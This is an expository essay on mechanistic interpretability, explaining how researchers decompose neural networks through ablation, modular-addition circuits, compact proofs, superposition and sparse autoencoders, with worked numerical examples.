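# Decomposing trained neural networks into human-readable parts: what is achieved and where the method stops

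## What it means to take a neural network apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a training procedure sets automatically from examples. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled binary. Anyone with the network's file can likewise look up every number, run the network on any input and alter any step of the calculation, but a network never had source code to recover. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the observation that people grow networks rather than build them, so they can know all of the arithmetic and still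 not know how the network does its task.

### Weights, activations and training

The adjustable constants are the network's weights, or parameters. The architecture is the layout that says which numbers the network multiplies and adds, and in what order. Its smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each number in a list by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

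a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same list as input, and their activations form the input list for the next layer.

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. For a language model the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next, averaged over a great deal of text. Gradient descent works out, for each weight w, how the loss L would change if that weight moved a little, and then moves it a small step η the other way:

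w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Training repeats this step a very large number of times. No part of the rule measures readability. If two settings of the weights give the same loss, the loss does not favor the one a person could follow.

### The transformer

Nearly all large language models share one architecture, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the start of the token's residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one block of the transformer, leaving out some rescaling, as

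h′ = h + Attn(h)
h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the residual stream. Because each block only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original list plus everything that the blocks so far have written. At the end the transformer converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Attn stands for a group of attention heads, which move information between tokens. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has "Aunt" again, heads match the second "Aunt" with the first and bring forward "Sally", the word that followed it. Each head determines where to look and what to copy in two separate calculations, each with its own weights.

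MLP stands for the layer made of neurons, which processes each token on its own:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is the nonlinear function. A neuron's row in the weight table W₁ determines what it responds to, and its column in W₂ determines what it adds to the stream when active. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but has 307,200 of these neurons, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), and frontier models have millions.

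### Divide, describe, test

Sawant and Krejčí describe reverse engineering as a cycle of three steps. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal against what the network does. If the test fails, they change the description or the division and repeat the cycle.

The basic test is ablation, which means removing a part and seeing how the output changes. Researchers can remove a part by setting its activation to zero, or by replacing the activation with its average over many inputs or its value on another input. If a certain attention head copies names, ablating it should impair the network's handling of names and leave its arithmetic mostly unchanged.

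Observing a part of a network is not enough to establish what it represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from earlier philosophical work for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and inserting the pattern when the property is absent must make the network err in the predicted way. Observation can establish only the first condition, because the other two require intervening on the network.

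A transformer is already divided into layers, heads and neurons, but for several years most of the field thought these parts were unsuitable units for analysis. Layers are too big to describe briefly; one MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons. Heads are smaller, but each still works with a list of 64 or 128 numbers, which is enough for it to do several jobs. Individual entries of the residual stream are even less suitable because they are arbitrary. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices that read and write it to match changes every entry but leaves the network's behavior exactly the same.

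It at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron means, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change the calculation. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to match one clean feature of the input. Many looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. A common example is a neuron in an image model that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The favored explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

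That verdict on neurons is now disputed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse as the learned features researchers devised to replace them, where "sparse" means that only a few units matter at a time. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, went further and blamed much of the apparent muddle in neurons on bad tools and too little imagination.

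### Two neurons, then four

A very small network shows what can go wrong even when every neuron has a clear description. Take one input x and two neurons, A and B, whose activations the output adds together:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Unit A outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Unit B outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Adding their outputs gives |x|, the size of x without its sign, so the two descriptions fully explain the function.

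Now add two more neurons, C and D, which both compute ReLU(x − 3). The output multiplies C by 7 and D by −7:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 7·ReLU(x − 3) − 7·ReLU(x − 3)

The last two terms always cancel, so g is still |x|. These are the contributions to the output for three inputs:

| Input x | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 14 | −14 | 5 |

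In this network, neurons C and D cancel each other out, so removing both leaves the output unchanged for every x. Describing each neuron separately gives a correct account of C, which raises the output steeply once x passes 3, and of D, which lowers it just as steeply, but wrongly suggests that something happens to the output at x = 3. Ablating one neuron at a time is even more misleading. Removing only C lowers the output at x = 5 from 5 to −9, which makes C look like the most important neuron in the network.

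The right division treats C and D as one part that does nothing, because their effects cancel. In this small example, the weights make that easy to see. If the cancellation were spread across fifty neurons, no two of them alike, a quick look at the weights would not reveal it. Trying every possible group would be infeasible, because four neurons have only 16 possible groups, but one layer of GPT-2 XL has 2 to the power 6,400.

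Elhage and colleagues saw hints of something similar in trained networks. Some neurons write to the residual stream nearly the opposite of what they read from it, and some heads do something similar, which would erase what earlier layers had written. They suggested that this frees up space in the stream. Space is scarce because, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers typically outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Such erasing would be useful, unlike anything C and D do, but describing a component that writes information without mentioning the one that erases it is misleading in the same way.

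An explanation can predict a network's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about how the network works. For example, a network can compute |x| as x + 2·ReLU(−x), using one neuron and a direct path from input to output, much like the path that the residual stream provides. The explanation "one neuron handles the positive numbers and another handles the negative ones" predicts every output correctly, but this network has only one neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well.

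### One output, one behavior, or the whole network

People who say they want to explain a network may have any of three goals, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

The narrowest kind of explanation covers a single output. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, provide this without examining the network's internals. LIME makes small changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. Interpretability researchers also trace single outputs through the inside of a network, which Barez and colleagues classify as work on query-level circuits. A circuit is a set of parts and the connections between them. In the four-neuron network, such an explanation might be that the output at x = 5 is 5 because A passed 5 along and the rest added up to zero. This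 would be correct, but it would not explain the output at x = −2.

A wider goal is to explain one behavior across many inputs. Researchers collect prompts that call for the behavior, then look for a circuit, a small set of parts that is enough to reproduce it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, describes testing a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with their averages and checking whether the behavior survives. If the averages come only from the test prompts, they still carry whatever those prompts have in common, so the parts outside the circuit still contribute to the behavior. Gao's team used a stricter test, with averages taken over the whole range of training text. A circuit that passes explains the behavior only on the collected prompts, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may be one of several mechanisms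 that jointly produce the behavior.

Gao's own goal is the broadest: to understand the network completely. Gao concedes that nobody has a rigorous definition of complete understanding, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. A commenter on the essay doubted that the goal makes sense at all, because the world is very detailed, networks absorb much of that detail, and no human can hold it in mind. The commenter argued that narrowing the question doesn't help much, since a fully reliable answer to even one question requires knowing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it.

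I think of this as the crux only for some uses, but they are important ones.

Behavioral tests can confirm that a network has a dangerous ability, but they can't show that it lacks one, because that is a claim about everything inside the network. If the four-neuron network had a fifth neuron that switched on at x = 1,000, any explanation built from inputs between −10 and 10 would miss it. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the related argument that safety calls for understanding how a system works as a whole, since only that lets people anticipate how it will respond to something new.

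### What "human-readable" demands

A readable account of a neural network has to be short. A printout of all the weights would be complete and accurate, but too long to be useful to a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them, just as "|x|" replaces an endless table of inputs and outputs. Compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

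The account also has to be checkable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. "This neuron has something to do with language" fails because almost any result would fit it. The account must also help predict how the network behaves on inputs that nobody looked at while writing it, and how altered versions of the network behave. A table of a thousand recorded outputs is easy to check, but it doesn't help predict the output for any other input.

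How exact the account must be depends on its purpose. Roughly steering a model takes less precision than guaranteeing that it will never do a certain thing. The precision needed also depends on the reader, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that networks may use concepts that people have no words for.

A network may not have a short account. For example, someone could fill an architecture with random weights, or add thousands of canceling groups like C and D to a network that otherwise works well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their hopes on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalize, meaning those that do well on inputs outside their training data. They consider the whole field unworkable if the conjecture is false. The conjecture doesn't cover other networks, so it matters whether a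 method has to handle every possible network or only those that people train and use.

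## Small networks that have been explained almost completely

The trained network that researchers have come closest to explaining completely is a small transformer that adds two whole numbers modulo a prime p. It gives the remainder after dividing their sum by p, so with p = 7, 3 + 6 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained such a network with p = 113 and worked out from its weights how it gets the answer.

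The network has one transformer block, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input and gives a score, called a logit, to each of the 113 possible answers. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the team trained the network on 30% of them. The network fitted those pairs early on but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became nearly perfect on the rest too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorizing the training pairs can't explain its accuracy on the others, so the network must have learned a method.

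### Addition as rotation

The network first places a on a circle by converting it into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole-number frequency. It does the same with b. When k = 1, the numbers 0 to p − 1 are arranged around the circle in their usual order. Other values of k change the order.

The attention heads and neurons then add the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

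cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network never has to subtract p. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 6 with p = 7 and k = 1. Each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. Their coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434) and (0.623, −0.782). The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the point at 102.9°, exactly where 2 sits. These are the scores for all seven candidates, with a second frequency added:

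| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but a second widens that answer's lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more when p = 113, because with only one frequency the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the right answer.

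Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights as well as in the outputs. The weights connecting the neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of the total size. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss greatly, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, so the part that the explanation leaves out was slightly harmful.

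The explanation also accounted for grokking. The team measured how well the partly trained network performed when restricted to the five frequencies it would eventually use. They found that the circular method developed steadily for thousands of passes while performance on new pairs stayed flat. That performance jumped later, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers.

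Formulas with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, but nobody had yet explained how ReLU neurons, which don't multiply their inputs, could produce the products in the identities.

### The clock and the pizza

A slight change to the architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention always gave a and b equal weight. They reported that the ordinary network used the method above, which they named the clock algorithm, and that the network with fixed attention used another, which they named the pizza algorithm.

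The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which gives a midpoint inside it. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so finding the line gives the answer. The score for each candidate becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. In the seven-number example, it is 0.22 for 3 + 6 and 1 for 1 + 1. Both sums give 2, so the clock algorithm would score them equally. When the researchers isolated a single circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

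With this method, the network can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both midpoints fall at the center. Using several circles with different frequencies compensates for this, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

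The pizza algorithm needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, but the details turned out to be more interesting. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, so the neurons have to double it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, set by an angle φ, and that its output weights use almost exactly 2φ. The angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding the neurons together therefore approximates an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

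∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs, apart from a constant and the distance factor. No single neuron here has a job worth describing on its own, since each one is a rectangle among many.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They examined one network of each kind that the earlier team had published. They grouped neurons that shared a frequency, rather than studying neurons one by one, and looked at what each group computed before the ReLU. In both networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points formed the pizza algorithm's disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for both kinds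 of attention. The researchers concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

If they are right, the original account needs correcting only at the step where the network combines the angles. Everyone in this dispute accepts the circle, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as a consistent finding across studies of the task.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, went further and argued that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and 13. Only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10, respectively. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a band of numbers that lie close together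 on its circle, and the bands overlap at the right answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the trained networks fit that prediction well.

So the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm in a coarse description and as two in a finer one. I don't think more data about the networks would settle which description is better, because that depends on what the explanation is for.

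### Other groups, other choices

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two elements. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on several groups and proposed a single method that networks could use to combine elements in all of them.

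The method uses a representation, which assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, meaning ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. That sum is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the circular method is a special case.

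Each finite group has a fixed, finite set of basic representations, which play the role that frequencies play in addition. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different representations from this set, in different numbers and in a different order. Researchers could therefore use theory to list the mechanisms a network might contain, but they still had to examine each network to find out which ones it had.

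Dashiell Stander and colleagues soon disputed even the network's method. They studied the same task and argued that the neurons work by sorting elements into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of the group. Both teams supported their accounts with interventions on the network.

### From network to Python program

All of these explanations took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (*Opening the AI black box*, 2024) automated the process for a simpler kind of network. Their system, MIPS, trains a recurrent network, which takes in a list one item at a time and updates a set of numbers called its hidden state. MIPS then turns the trained network into a short Python program.

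MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly and simplifies its weights without changing its behavior. It then looks for discrete values in the hidden state. For the network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. Once every state is labeled with bits or whole numbers, lookup tables can describe the whole network, and MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that fit the tables.

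The program for binary addition is the method children learn at school, with one of the two bits holding the output digit and the other the carry. The simplification step also makes programs easier to read. Without it, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list is full of constants such as 483 and 190 that eventually cancel out. The simplified version just stores five numbers and adds them.

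MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already dropped any task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the 30 failures came from extracting the algorithm. In the two main kinds of failure, the hidden state was not cleanly discrete. Sometimes noise blurred the values and put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information as a continuous quantity. MIPS sometimes failed on slightly harder versions of tasks it had solved. It extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. The researchers thought MIPS had come close to solving many of the tasks it failed.

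For binary addition, the researchers also proved that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network might still differ from it on some untested input.

### Explanations as proofs

Compact proofs address that gap by proving something about the network itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

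The researchers test such an explanation by using it to design a calculation that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. Where the explanation leaves something open, the calculation uses the worst case. They prove that the bound holds for any weights, so a wrong explanation can make the bound too low but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

Two ways of proving a lower bound on the network's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. One is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy, and the other is to use the trivial bound of zero. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high bound with far less calculation than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

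The team tried 102 proof strategies. These three show the trade-off, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Dimensions left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The second strategy relies on a proof that if this kind of network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. This reduces the computation needed to verify the network's accuracy by a factor of about four million, while lowering the accuracy that can be guaranteed by less than five percentage points. The next reduction in computation is only a factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

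Much of that loss comes from noise in the weights. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is almost a single pattern, in which bigger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A proof could save work by simplifying each matrix separately, but it would then have to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. That allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless.

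For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that arguments about the typical case may have to replace worst-case proofs. So a loose bound can result from a bad explanation, or from a good one that leaves some random error unexplained.

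A tight bound is much more informative, as the dispute over groups showed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects and turned the coset explanation into a proof. The resulting lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. They concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. Their own explanation, which adds that structure, gave a lower bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input.

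For roughly half of the networks, the new proof also gave 0%. The researchers examined these networks and found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires. Interventions were worse at detecting such mismatches. The tests that had supported the coset explanation gave similar results on a network that it could not fit.

People still have to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of many layers as a sum of a few learned features. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. It attributes each neuron's input to one feature at a time, but the strongest feature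 supplied only 30% of that input on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the errors are still too large for a meaningful bound on the full model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles larger pretrained transformers by proving less about them. It starts from a mechanism that researchers have observed on one input and certifies that the mechanism persists under all sufficiently small changes to that input. Some published findings fail this test, even though they look as solid on a single input as those that pass. The certificates don't cover larger changes, so they can't be combined into an account of the whole network.

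### Why these networks were tractable

In every near-complete case, the researchers knew what the network was supposed to compute before they analyzed it. Addition modulo 113 has one right answer for each input, and its mathematics was already well understood, so the team could recognize sines and cosines when they appeared in the weights. Nobody can write down the correct function for next-word prediction in advance.

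The networks were also tiny and did only one job. Nanda and colleagues note that their network used a single circuit to solve its task, while larger models use many circuits on much harder tasks. Small size also let researchers compare an explanation with the network's actual behavior on every input. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could run every possible list. Even a short prompt to a language model has far too many possible versions to run them all, so explanations of such models have to be judged without checking every input.

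## Splitting activations into learned features

Researchers who want to explain a language model first look for parts they can describe one at a time. Neurons seemed unsuitable because so many were polysemantic. The most popular substitute has been the learned feature, a direction in activation space that a second network finds through training. The theory of superposition explains why such directions might exist and why they might outnumber neurons.

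### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network small enough to check by hand. Its input is a list x of features, most of which are zero at any one time. The network squeezes x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′.

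With five equally important features, two dimensions, and each feature active 5% of the time, the trained directions form a regular pentagon, so neighboring directions are 360°/5 = 72° apart. The network reads a feature back by multiplying h by that feature's direction. For directions of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, it reads cos 0° = 1. Its two neighbors read cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the two features farther away read cos 144° ≈ −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. These are the readings for several inputs, with b = 0:

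| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the two leaks of 0.31 add up to a squared error of about 0.19. The network could avoid leaks by giving two features a dimension each and dropping the other three, but the error would then be 1 whenever a dropped feature was active, or 0.6 on average. The pentagon has a lower error only because the ReLU sets the readings of −0.81 to zero. Without the ReLU, those readings would raise the total error to 1.5. Purely linear networks therefore never gain by storing more features than they have dimensions. A slightly negative b reduces the leaks further but also makes weak features read too low.

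In the third row of the table, features 1 and 3 together look mostly like feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more coincide on only 2.3% of inputs, so such mistakes are rare enough to be tolerable. If each were active half the time, two or more would coincide on 81% of inputs. When all five are active at full strength, they cancel out completely. In a version of the experiment where the features differed in importance and were always active, the trained network kept only the two most important.

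Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² ≈ 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. In a toy network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at values such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. The researchers suspected that some of this neatness was peculiar to the toy. Making one feature much rarer than the others distorted the pentagon and eventually broke it into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Features of real text differ widely in how common they are, so the geometry inside a language model is probably much messier.

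A large network also has far more dimensions. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√1600, or 0.025, so the leak between any two features can be tiny.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to train away polysemanticity by letting very few neurons be active at a time, in some cases only one. The neurons still responded to unrelated things. An example with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by its own next token, shows why. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly in that case and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens,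 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The dispute of 2026 was partly about whether superposition was the right explanation for large models at all.

### The assumption that features are directions

The toy network stores features as directions because its designers built it that way. For real networks, this is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

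activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The best-known evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark, 2024) cites Lewis Smith's argument that the evidence supports only a weak form of the hypothesis, in which networks represent some things as directions. In the strong form, everything a network computes with is a direction, and each direction has a meaning that a person can state by itself. Finding many examples of directions does little to support the strong form.

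Lewis Smith argues against the strong form partly by analogy with chess. A program that searches 200 moves ahead may choose one move over another without storing the reason anywhere, because the choice comes out of the whole search. A network could likewise have knowledge, or act as if it had a goal, without a direction for it. Some directions might also have a clear job but no meaning in terms of the text, like a variable that counts repetitions in a computer program. The strong form also leads to a regress. Saying that a network recognizes Arabic because it has an "Arabic" direction leaves open how it computes that direction, and at some point the explanation has to describe a procedure.

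If this is right, people could list every feature in a network, check that each is harmless, and still miss something dangerous. Directions would still be useful for finding examples of worrying behavior, since that doesn't require a complete list.

The strong form of the hypothesis is hard to refute because its defenders can change what they count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on that choice. In a case cited by Bricken and colleagues, Li and colleagues found a network whose features did not seem to be directions, and Nanda then found a different description of the features under which they were directions.

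### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to do this. The language model itself stays fixed, and the SAE learns to rewrite its activations x:

Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre
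Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, most of whose numbers should be zero. The decoder multiplies each number in z by a direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. These columns make up a learned dictionary. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the numbers in z. A larger λ gives fewer nonzero numbers in z and a worse reconstruction. The columns have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the numbers in z smaller.

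In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same point as feature 2 at strength 0.62. An SAE with the right five directions could reconstruct that point either way, but the sparsity penalty is 2λ for the pair and 0.62λ for feature 2 alone, so it favors feature 2. This is usually correct, because feature 2 is active by itself 19 times as often as features 1 and 3 are active together, but it is wrong whenever the pair is active.

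This penalty also pushes all activations toward zero, even those that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by using TopK, which sets all but the k largest numbers in z to zero, and training on the reconstruction error alone. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each entry. After training, people or language models describe each entry by looking at the text that activates it.

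An SAE describes the information present at one point in the network, but not how the next layer transforms it. Two SAEs, one before an MLP layer and one after it, still leave the neurons in between unexplained. A transcoder takes the layer's input h and predicts its output:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
MLP(h) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The transcoder's loss is its error in predicting the layer's output plus the same sparsity penalty. The transcoder can then replace the layer, with a large set of rarely active entries in place of the neurons. This makes connections much easier to trace. Apart from rescaling, the direct effect of an entry in one layer on an entry in a later layer is the first entry's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder column and the later entry's encoder row. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of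 Analysis* that Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders this way to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. However, a transcoder can predict a layer's output well while computing it differently from the layer.

### What the dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They mostly analyzed a dictionary with 4,096 entries. One entry responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Ablating the entry made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic. This is good evidence that the model used this entry's direction, because SAE training doesn't use information from later in the network.

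No single neuron matched the Arabic entry. The entry drew substantially on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A dictionary trained on a second transformer, with different random starting weights, contained a very similar entry, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The team had chosen the Arabic entry because it was one of the easier cases. In a wider sample, a human rater usually had a confident explanation for a dictionary entry but could not even suggest one for the median neuron.

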